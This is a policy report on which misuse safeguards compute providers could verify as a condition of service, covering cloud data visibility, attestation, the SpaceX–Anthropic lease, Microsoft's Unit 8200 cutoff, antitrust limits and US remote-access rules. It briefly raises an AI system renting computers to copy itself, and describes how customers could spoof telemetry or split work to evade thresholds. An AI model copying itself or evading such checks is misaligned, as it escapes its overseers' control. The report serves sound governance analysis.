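# Which misuse safeguards a compute provider could verify as a condition of service

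## What a compute provider is and what it can see

A compute provider is a company that supplies computing power for AI by selling chips or renting them out. Training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and few companies can supply that many. NVIDIA is the leading designer of these chips, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent them out from their own data centres. A developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, therefore has few providers to choose from. This gives a provider some leverage, because it could refuse to serve a developer that lacks basic safeguards against misuse.

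A compute provider can refuse chips to a developer that lacks safeguards more easily than it can check a developer's claim to have them. Outsiders rarely check such claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies that developers publish and found third-party verification of developers' safeguards against misuse "almost fully absent". Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati AI company, described any outside check, and both left it to their own discretion.

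Four safeguards are the obvious candidates for a condition of service. Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft, because a thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. A monitored API keeps the weights with the operator and lets people reach the model only over a network, where the operator can use filters or logs to catch anyone seeking help with a cyberattack. Identity checks, which bankers call know-your-customer (KYC) checks, make it harder for sanctioned or criminal customers to get access under another name. A non-release commitment is a developer's promise not to publish a model's weights, or not to offer the model beyond a named group, and is meant to keep a dangerous model away from unvetted people.

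How much of this a provider can check depends first of all on what it sells.

### Vendor, landlord and platform operator

When a chip vendor sells its chips, it normally gives up possession of them and loses most of its knowledge about them. It knows how many it sold and to whom, but the buyer is often not the user. NVIDIA's accounts for fiscal 2026 separate direct customers (distributors, server makers, clouds and some AI developers) from indirect customers, who buy through them. One direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* lists as a risk factor the resale of its products on an unauthorised "gray market", which makes demand hard to forecast. A vendor that has trouble estimating total demand cannot be expected to know what a particular chip is being used for.

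The chips also do not send data to their manufacturer by default. When NVIDIA announced monitoring software for owners of its chips in December 2025, it said that the service was opt-in, customer-installed and read-only, and that its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. NVIDIA receives data only from owners who install its agent, a small program on each server that sends an inventory of chips and a stream of readings on power, temperature, utilisation and faults.

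In infrastructure rental, the ordinary cloud business, the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them, while the cloud company manages the building, power supply and network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the information cloud companies collect about their customers, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. Account records hold names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses people log in from. Billing systems record which hardware the customer asked for and how many hours it ran. For maintenance, the company also tracks power draw and the volume of traffic between servers.

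Some of these records are harder to fake than others. Heim and colleagues judge the hardware configuration and the hours "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to disguise. A customer can distort its power and network patterns, but only by running its work less efficiently, which is expensive at this scale. Identity data is the least reliable, since customers can spoof much of it. What the provider can see also depends on the type of rental. Usually the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of software underneath the customer's own that manages the machine. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the server, so the provider has difficulty measuring how busy the chips' cores and memory are, though it still controls the network.

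*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of such records as deployable today. The main gap is that each cloud company sees only its own machines, not the customer's private data centre or anything the customer rents from a competitor.

Physical readings can reveal what kind of job is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of one chip to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Such readings may not reveal the job's purpose, because a model that tutors chemistry students could draw the same power during training as one that helps make nerve agents. To tell them apart, the provider would need the code, the training data or the prompts, none of which it has by default.

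On a managed model platform, the cloud company operates the endpoint through which customers use a model. Prompts and answers pass through its software, so it can filter or log them as far as its contracts allow. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests automated monitoring of a targeted subset of cloud users for signs of misuse. It notes that monitoring content might have to wait for better privacy technology where customers rent hardware to run their own models.

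Running the endpoint does not show the platform operator how the developer trained the model or what copies of the weights exist elsewhere. The operator may not know who the end users are either, because when a company builds an app on the platform, the operator's customer is that company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore treats the developer, the company that serves the model and the end user as separate possible adversaries. Identity checks also get harder at this stage, because a procedure designed for a few large customers with long jobs must handle masses of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Most of the twenty mechanisms in that survey already have some commercial technology behind them, but they work only if whoever serves the model cooperates.

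Amazon, Microsoft and Google each rent out machines and run managed platforms, so the same company may be able to read some customers' prompts but not others'.

### Why the landlord cannot look inside

The large cloud providers have worked hard to make themselves unable to read customers' data on their machines, because customers with valuable secrets would otherwise stay away. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes the arrangements at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are much alike.

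The cloud company secures the buildings, hardware and network, while the customer secures its own applications and data. This split complicates the security of model weights. A provider can vouch for its locks and firewalls, but the developer is responsible for preventing an employee from copying the weights to a badly protected folder.

Customers can encrypt their files with keys that they hold themselves, so the cloud company cannot decrypt what it stores. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data during computation, however, because a processor must decrypt data to compute with it. Confidential computing adds this protection by making data readable only inside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment. The hardware keeps everything else on the machine out of this area, including the cloud company's own software.

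AWS has built a barrier of this kind into its ordinary rentals. According to AWS, its Nitro System, the platform underneath its rented machines, gives no one, whatever their rank, a way to log in to a host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff carry out maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can reach customer data. As a result, engineers sometimes cannot debug an obscure fault in place and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

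Contracts further limit providers' access to customer data. Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser. They let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, but also require security measures that include encryption. Lu found no public indication that the leading clouds examine the content of models their customers train, and argues that a US law forcing them to do so could be an unreasonable search under the Constitution.

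A customer can remove the contractual limit by consenting to inspection as a condition of service. The technical limit is the greater obstacle, because consent does not give AWS staff a way into a Nitro host. The customer would have to hand over the material, and the provider would have to trust that it was the right material.

Confidential computing offers a way to narrow that problem through attestation. The chip carries a secret key. On request, it takes measurements of its firmware and configuration, which work like fingerprints, and signs them with the key. A verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with reference values for an untampered system, and returns a pass or a fail. The method extends to software. According to AWS, a customer can use attestation to prove to an outsider that a rented machine started up correctly and runs only trusted programs and drivers.

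Heim and colleagues see this as a way for a developer to prove one fact about its work, such as that it ran a particular safety test, while keeping its code and data hidden. In 2024 nobody had fully validated such techniques in production, though several groups were building software for them. Even with better engineering, attestation can establish that a certain filter is running but not whether it catches anything, so someone still has to test the filter.

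### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers in the oversight of AI. As a securer, the provider protects the premises, hardware and network around a model. As a record keeper, it keeps information on who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and whether the work matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off service.

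They also describe how a check might work. The provider would list the hardware configurations large enough to train a frontier model, of which there may be only a few. It would verify the identity of any customer who requests one and have them declare the intended use. An automated classifier would then compare the declaration with the power, network and utilisation readings, and staff would follow up on doubtful results.

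By their own assessment, some of the roles are far more feasible than others. Shutting down an account is highly feasible, and so is record keeping, which providers already do. Identity checks are likely feasible if the process is rigorous. Security measures in the usual cloud arrangement will probably stop opportunistic thieves if the customer does its part, but will almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. Without seeing the customer's code or data, a provider cannot verify details of either, or cut off one particular model while leaving the rest of the account alone. A provider is therefore much better equipped to punish a breach than to notice one. Of the four safeguards, only identity checks rely mainly on information that a provider already collects.

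The scheme also assumes that the provider wants to find out. Google develops models in its own data centres, OpenAI has had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic has had them to Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases and call for additional outside scrutiny.

### Four grades of evidence

A provider that says it has "verified" a safeguard may have checked its own systems or only read a statement from the customer. Four grades of evidence distinguish such cases. Evidence is measured if the provider reads it from its own systems, attested if hardware signs it, audited if an independent inspector has examined it, and declared if the customer merely states it. A safeguard is auditable if any of the first three is available, and rests on trust if there is only a declaration.

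Take a simple claim: "this customer rents 10,000 chips". For the landlord the number is measured. Its own systems assign the chips and bill for the hours, and it can work out a ceiling on what the customer could have done with them:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Without seeing a customer's code, a compute provider can estimate how much computation the customer could perform from the type and number of chips and the length of the rental. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second at the 16-bit precision widely used in training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 of these chips could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at full utilisation, and about 2.6 × 10^25 at a more realistic 34%. Both figures are below the 10^26 FLOP threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked,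 required developers to report a training run.

The evidence for the words "this customer" is weaker. The name on the account comes from documents the customer supplied, so it is only declared until someone checks who is behind it. A claim that mixes two grades of evidence is only as reliable as the weaker one.

Once a chip vendor has sold its chips, it cannot measure anything itself, but it may obtain attestation. If the owner opts in to NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, each chip signs its measurements and NVIDIA checks them daily or on demand. Passes from 10,000 different chips would be good evidence that the chips are genuine and their firmware is intact, but would not show who is renting them. The service attests only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so a fleet of older H100s would not qualify. The signature should not be treated as evidence that the agent's other readings are accurate,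 since an operator can spoof or replay on-chip telemetry, such as reports of power draw, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out.

An auditor could instead go through the rental contracts and usage logs, or walk through the data centre and count the machines. The value of an audit depends on who chose the auditor and what the auditor examined. AWS, for example, engaged the British security firm NCC Group to review its promise that staff cannot reach customer data. The report found no gaps "as a matter of design", and Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists seven specific claims that the report supported, including that no employee can log in to a host. This is stronger evidence than a promise, but AWS commissioned the review of its own architecture, and such a review cannot establish that every machine in every data centre matches the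 design today.

Finally, a customer can declare that it rents 10,000 chips. The provider does not need this declaration, because its own records show the number. But those records cover only its own machines, so it must take the customer's word that the customer has no other chips elsewhere.

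## Conditions set by private providers: SpaceX and Anthropic, Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In May 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX could take back the computing power it was renting to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. SpaceX, his rocket company, had acquired the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, when it bought his AI company xAI earlier that year. Anthropic develops the Claude models, which compete with xAI's Grok. Eight months earlier, Microsoft had cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit for breaking its terms of use. Both companies had to judge a customer's conduct from the sort of records that any cloud company holds, and neither was checking one of the four safeguards.

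### The Colossus lease

Anthropic announced the lease on 6 May. The lease covered all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*. Anthropic was short of computing power, and SpaceX had some to spare. xAI had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites.

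Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". He changed his mind after meeting senior Anthropic leaders the week before the announcement, and said he "was impressed", as Axios recounted in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. He then wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

It is unclear whether that sentence binds anyone. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that SpaceX left it out of the press release and that it might not be in the contract. SpaceX did not file the contract with its prospectus. When staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, asked about this, SpaceX replied that these were ordinary business agreements on which it did not substantially depend, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).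 SpaceX did summarise the agreements in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock market listing. The summary covers the price, the length, the exit terms and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but does not mention harm to humanity. This is some evidence that the contract has no such clause, though the summary may have left it out.

In its first public filing, on 20 May, SpaceX put the price of the lease at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg Law put the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the filing that let either party leave on 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either party could cancel on 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if computing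 power became scarce. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as contradicting the three-year deal.

The amended prospectus of 1 June largely reconciles the two accounts. Either party could end the lease with 90 days' notice, but only after an initial three months, so Anthropic could count on the chips for about 180 days, although it had agreed a price for three years. By 1 June the lease also covered part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs.

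The deal has since become much larger. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that compared the two companies' filings, quotes the new exit terms, which cover two agreements. Neither side can cancel the first before January 2027 or the second before March. Cancelling then takes 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027. In November, Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Musk*. That would be about thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1.

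### What would count as harming humanity

If a terrorist uses Claude to plan an attack and Anthropic's filters miss it, it is hard to say whether Anthropic's AI has engaged in actions that harm humanity. The terrorist carried out the attack, with the model's help, and the victims may number a dozen, which is terrible but not usually what people mean by humanity. If only a catastrophe counts, it would be too late for SpaceX to prevent the harm by taking back its chips. A looser reading might be broad enough to include putting translators out of work.

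The condition also depends on results, not on the precautions a developer takes. A developer with no filters would comply until something went wrong, and one with excellent filters could still be in breach through bad luck. A condition meant to make developers adopt safeguards should depend on precautions instead.

Musk reserved the decision for SpaceX, where he is chief executive and chairman and controls the election of the board. He mentioned no arbitrator, standard of proof or appeal. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the wording of the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". He put the chance of the deal surviving two years at 80%, and attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

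The evidence is the weakest part. Like other compute providers, SpaceX cannot by default read its customer's prompts and answers. Anthropic also spreads its work over chips at several cloud companies, using its own software to assign each job. If a harmful answer from Claude came to light, SpaceX would probably not know whether its own machines had produced it. Anthropic's logs could show where the answer was produced, but SpaceX would then be relying on its customer's word.

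Musk's meetings with Anthropic's leaders provided evidence of the same quality. A visitor may be able to judge from a few conversations whether people seem competent and sincere, but not how often a filter fails or whether the weights are safe from theft. Musk did not claim to have tested either.

SpaceX may not need the harm condition, because once the initial periods are over, it can end the lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. A harm clause would add something only before then, or if SpaceX wanted to switch the machines off the same day. SpaceX physically controls the site, so it could switch them off with or without a clause, and the contract would determine who owed whom money afterwards.

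A right to end the lease without giving a reason is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove anything. For the same reason, it gives Anthropic no incentive to maintain any particular safeguard. SpaceX might end the lease because of a disaster, or because it needs the chips for Grok. In its prospectus, SpaceX says the arrangement allows "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives".

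SpaceX could check a condition only if the condition named a safeguard and a form of proof. For example, Anthropic could agree to have an outside tester attack its filters twice a year and to give SpaceX the results. SpaceX could suspend service if Anthropic failed the test and did not fix the problem within a month. The parties could still argue about the quality of the test, but the dispute would concern something the tester had observed.

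### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's rule was narrower. Its standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

On 6 August 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in The Guardian (*A million calls an hour*) that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of a vast number of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They said the system had been running since 2022. They worked with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, and drew on leaked documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

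Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services once. In May 2025, after earlier press reports and employee protests, it said it had interviewed dozens of employees, gone through documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It also conceded that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

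The Guardian's story prompted a second review, for which Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the first results to employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's content. The records supported parts of the story, including details of the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

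Smith explained that Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation because it has promised to protect their privacy. He also thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources were outside Microsoft and knew things the company could not find out for itself without breaking that promise.

Microsoft had bills for the storage in the Netherlands before August, but it had no reason to look at those subscriptions and no idea what was in them. An archive of intercepted calls and an archive of television programmes could produce much the same bill. Microsoft's first review, done without a description of the content, missed the problem. The journalists' sources provided that description, and Microsoft then used its usage records to confirm the amount of storage, its location and the services used. The shutdown came 50 days after the story.

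Microsoft may also have had better records than most providers. The Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 on security for the project, and that kind of work produces emails. When a customer rents machines without asking for help, the provider has mostly invoices.

A cloud provider would be in a similar position if an AI developer quietly switched off its misuse filters for one large client. If someone told the provider where to look, it could confirm that the client's traffic had grown or had moved to separate machines. The tip would most likely come from an employee, so the provider could require, as a condition of service, that the developer let its staff report breaches to the provider or an auditor without being punished.

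The shutdown may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian reported in September that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

### Whether a provider would enforce a condition

Microsoft gave up some subscriptions but kept the customer. A provider that cut off a frontier developer would lose far more business. But SpaceX told the SEC in June that, if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because such computing power was scarce. If that is right, enforcement would cost the provider little, since another customer would soon replace the one it cut off.

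The argument has weakened as Anthropic's share of SpaceX's income has grown. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion out of $14.6 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's total if its other revenue stayed the same. In late November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the two tenants' combined share of SpaceX's income at more than half. Few companies could take over a lease the size of Anthropic's, and SpaceX would earn nothing from the machines while it looked for a new tenant.

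Amazon, Google and Microsoft have another reason to hesitate, because they own parts of Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the prospectus exhibits that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If it does, Google would be paying Anthropic to grow while deciding whether to suspend it. The stakes also bring little formal influence over safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of shares, issued mainly to strategic business partners, that generally carries no vote.

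The same three companies also expect large cloud payments from Anthropic, whose draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to AWS and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. All three companies use Anthropic's models as well. If Google stopped service over a failed safety audit, it would hurt its own investment, cloud revenue and supply of Claude.

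A provider that competes with its customer is tempted to be too strict, and is likely to see breaches that aren't there. SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have their own AI products. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn things about its business that help them compete. Inspections would increase these risks, because a provider that checked Anthropic's filters and security would learn how they are built, and could find fault with them if it wanted the chips back. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, and investors are likely to overlook real breaches. An outside auditor whom the provider cannot dismiss should therefore decide whether the customer has complied.

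The force of a threat to cut off service depends on where else the developer can go. Anthropic has four large cloud suppliers and software that moves work between several makes of chip, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. It is also starting a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners will secure sites and power and run data centres for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. These arrangements spread Anthropic's dependence over more companies but do not end it, because other companies still run the data centres.

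In the short run, a supplier can still do serious damage. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX's supply could end in the spring of 2027, before the capacity meant to replace it arrives. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depend on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or are open to termination. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027. SpaceX could therefore hurt Anthropic badly for most of next year, though it has little information for deciding whether to do so and would itself lose a great deal.

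### Joint conditions and antitrust law

Cloud companies could agree on common conditions to keep a customer refused by Microsoft from moving to Amazon, but such an agreement would be legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to supply someone (a group boycott) is a classic example.

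Courts hold some boycotts illegal without considering any justification. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court suggested that this rule suits boycotts by groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. The largest cloud companies acting together might well fit that description. In other cases, courts weigh the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits, under what is called the rule of reason.

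A safety motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. It could likewise reject a claim by cloud companies that they refused a developer because unsafe AI harms the public. The companies would have a stronger defense if they showed that a common standard helps the market work, for instance by letting a developer use one audit for every provider. Courts are also more tolerant of standards set through an open procedure that no interested company controls. But the main cloud companies sell AI models themselves, so any developer they turned away could claim they were excluding a rival.

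Public statements may be enough to attract a suit. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Two of the defendants, Google and SpaceX's AI arm, rent computing power to a third, Anthropic. The plaintiffs have to infer an agreement from speeches and interviews. If providers signed common terms for cutting off developers, future plaintiffs could point to those terms as the agreement and would only need to argue about whether they were reasonable.

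Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell providers which exchanges are safe, such as sharing test methods, and which are not, such as deciding together whom to refuse. Private plaintiffs like the subscribers could still sue, because the guidance would not bind them.

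A provider that acts alone has much more freedom. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the courts have recognised a company's general right to choose its customers and to announce in advance the terms on which it will refuse to deal. It may even copy a competitor's published terms, because similar conduct without an agreement does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But a monopolist can violate Section 2 if it refuses supply in order to keep its monopoly, so a dominant chip vendor would have to take more care than one of several cloud companies. Microsoft acted alone against Unit 8200 and needed nobody's permission. When a provider acts alone, however, the customer can look for another with looser terms, and a single company, perhaps a competitor of the customer, both sets the rule and judges whether it has been broken.

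A law that bound all providers would avoid the antitrust problem, since they would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. Companies can lobby together for such a law without breaking the Sherman Act. A law could also define a breach, appoint inspectors and give the customer a right to appeal, none of which Musk's condition does. But passing a law would take longer than announcing a condition on X, as Musk did, and the US government has struggled to complete even the first step, requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

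## Identity checks on those who rent compute: US rules from 2024 to 2026

In 2023 no US law required a cloud company to verify who was renting its AI chips. Export controls barred the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with know-your-customer checks like those banks make.

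A compute provider needs identity checks to enforce its other conditions of service, because a developer that lost service for failing a safety test could otherwise return under another company's name. The checks do not show whether a developer filters its model's answers or protects its weights.

Egan and Heim's scheme, which the Commerce Department would run, would apply above a threshold for the total number of operations a customer buys. Providers can easily calculate this total because they already bill by the chip-hour. The government would set the threshold high enough that only frontier developers would exceed it, and would revise it as training became more efficient. For customers above the threshold, providers would have to collect identity information, look for signs of fraud and keep records. They would also report any customer that matched the government's "high-risk" profile,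 and the government could then order them to refuse service.

They preferred this to a ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would cost American companies business and push China to build its own supply. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, while a government cannot recall one after export.

A customer could evade the threshold by splitting its work among several providers, each of which would see only a small job. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information, and asked the government to explain how they could do so without breaking antitrust law. Reports to the government would not by themselves expose split work, since no provider would have a reason to report a customer below the threshold.

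The customer might also be an AI system renting computers to copy itself. Egan and Heim raise this possibility and suggest that providers make sure a legitimate legal entity is behind each account.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule drew on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers for their attacks. President Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023. It told compute providers to alert the government when foreign users trained models that could be used maliciously.

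Lu lists what a provider would have had to report about such a training run: the fact that it had taken place, the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and the means and source of payment. Cloud companies already hold most of this information, but customers can fake much of it. The payment details are probably the most useful, because a bank will usually have made its own checks on the account holder.

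The duty applied only if the model in a run met two conditions. The model had to either be a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data with at least tens of billions of parameters, or match technical criteria that the department would set. It also had to have capabilities that could "aid or automate" malicious activity online. The draft's examples included tricking people into revealing passwords, flooding a website with traffic until it fails, and producing misinformation.

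The second condition would have been hard for providers to apply. Read literally, it covered every large language model, because any competent chatbot can write a persuasive fraudulent email. On a narrower reading, the provider would have had to judge the abilities of a model that it could not inspect and that the customer had not finished training. Lu points out that the draft did not explain how to determine a model's capabilities and left the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. In practice, a provider would have had to ask the customer, and a malicious customer would have lied.

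President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still have required identity checks on foreign customers. It had not done so by the autumn of 2025, when Lu's article still described the rule as a draft. The next binding text on the subject came from export control law.

### The rule of November 2026

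Export controls had not previously covered cloud rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The controls on the chips themselves did depend on ownership. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advised sellers to investigate each customer's corporate structure.

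When BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China in January 2026, it also required the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote access. Under the notice (Federal Register, 2026), applicants had to list any remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and several other places, or owned by companies based there. These requirements did not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in Malaysia that belonged to someone else.

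The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers that case. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A data centre that starts serving such companies after the chips are delivered must get a licence itself. The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

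Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

total processing performance = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length of each number in bits

An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. This threshold is low, since at the 34% utilisation used earlier, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a fiftieth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

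Egan and Heim wanted to count operations over time, whereas BIS counts capacity. Capacity is simpler to check, because a data centre's operator knows on the first day how many chips it has assigned to a customer. But a customer can stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share work over a network as one, but separate companies' data centres would not normally count as linked. A customer could easily run copies of a finished model in each, though training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

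The official text requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Its summary does not name any document that would satisfy this. The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. A court can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask, so a data centre cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. But a data centre that asked sensible questions and received good forgeries would have a strong defence, so the rule punishes carelessness better than it prevents deception.

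The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The same chips can train a recommender system or a language model, so a data centre that can't see the customer's code or data will have to rely largely on the customer's description of the work.

Under its official text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirm was on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported on 16 November that the rule took effect immediately, but BIS had only put the text on public display that day. Data centres that were already providing large volumes of computing to the listed companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until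 19 January 2027.

BIS separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. The rule came out days after NVIDIA's chief executive resigned amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting one company, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. That seems right, since a blacklisted company can form a new one, and a test based on the ultimate parent should cover both.

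However, the test is a crude way to prevent misuse because it depends on where a company's parent has its headquarters. Chinese developers need a licence and American ones do not, regardless of how careful they are.

Congress may give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating rented compute. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a company blog post. House passage was still the latest step the Associated Press reported on 16 November, and the bill needs the Senate's approval to become law. The bill matters even with the rule in force, because BIS has had to regulate rental indirectly, through the export and later use of the chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legal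 status of earlier deployments "contestable", and a statute that named remote access would leave less open to dispute.

### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments for checks based on risk instead of nationality. Providers would identify anyone obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or elevated access to a model's high-risk capabilities. They would also find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for later activity that suggests a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse.

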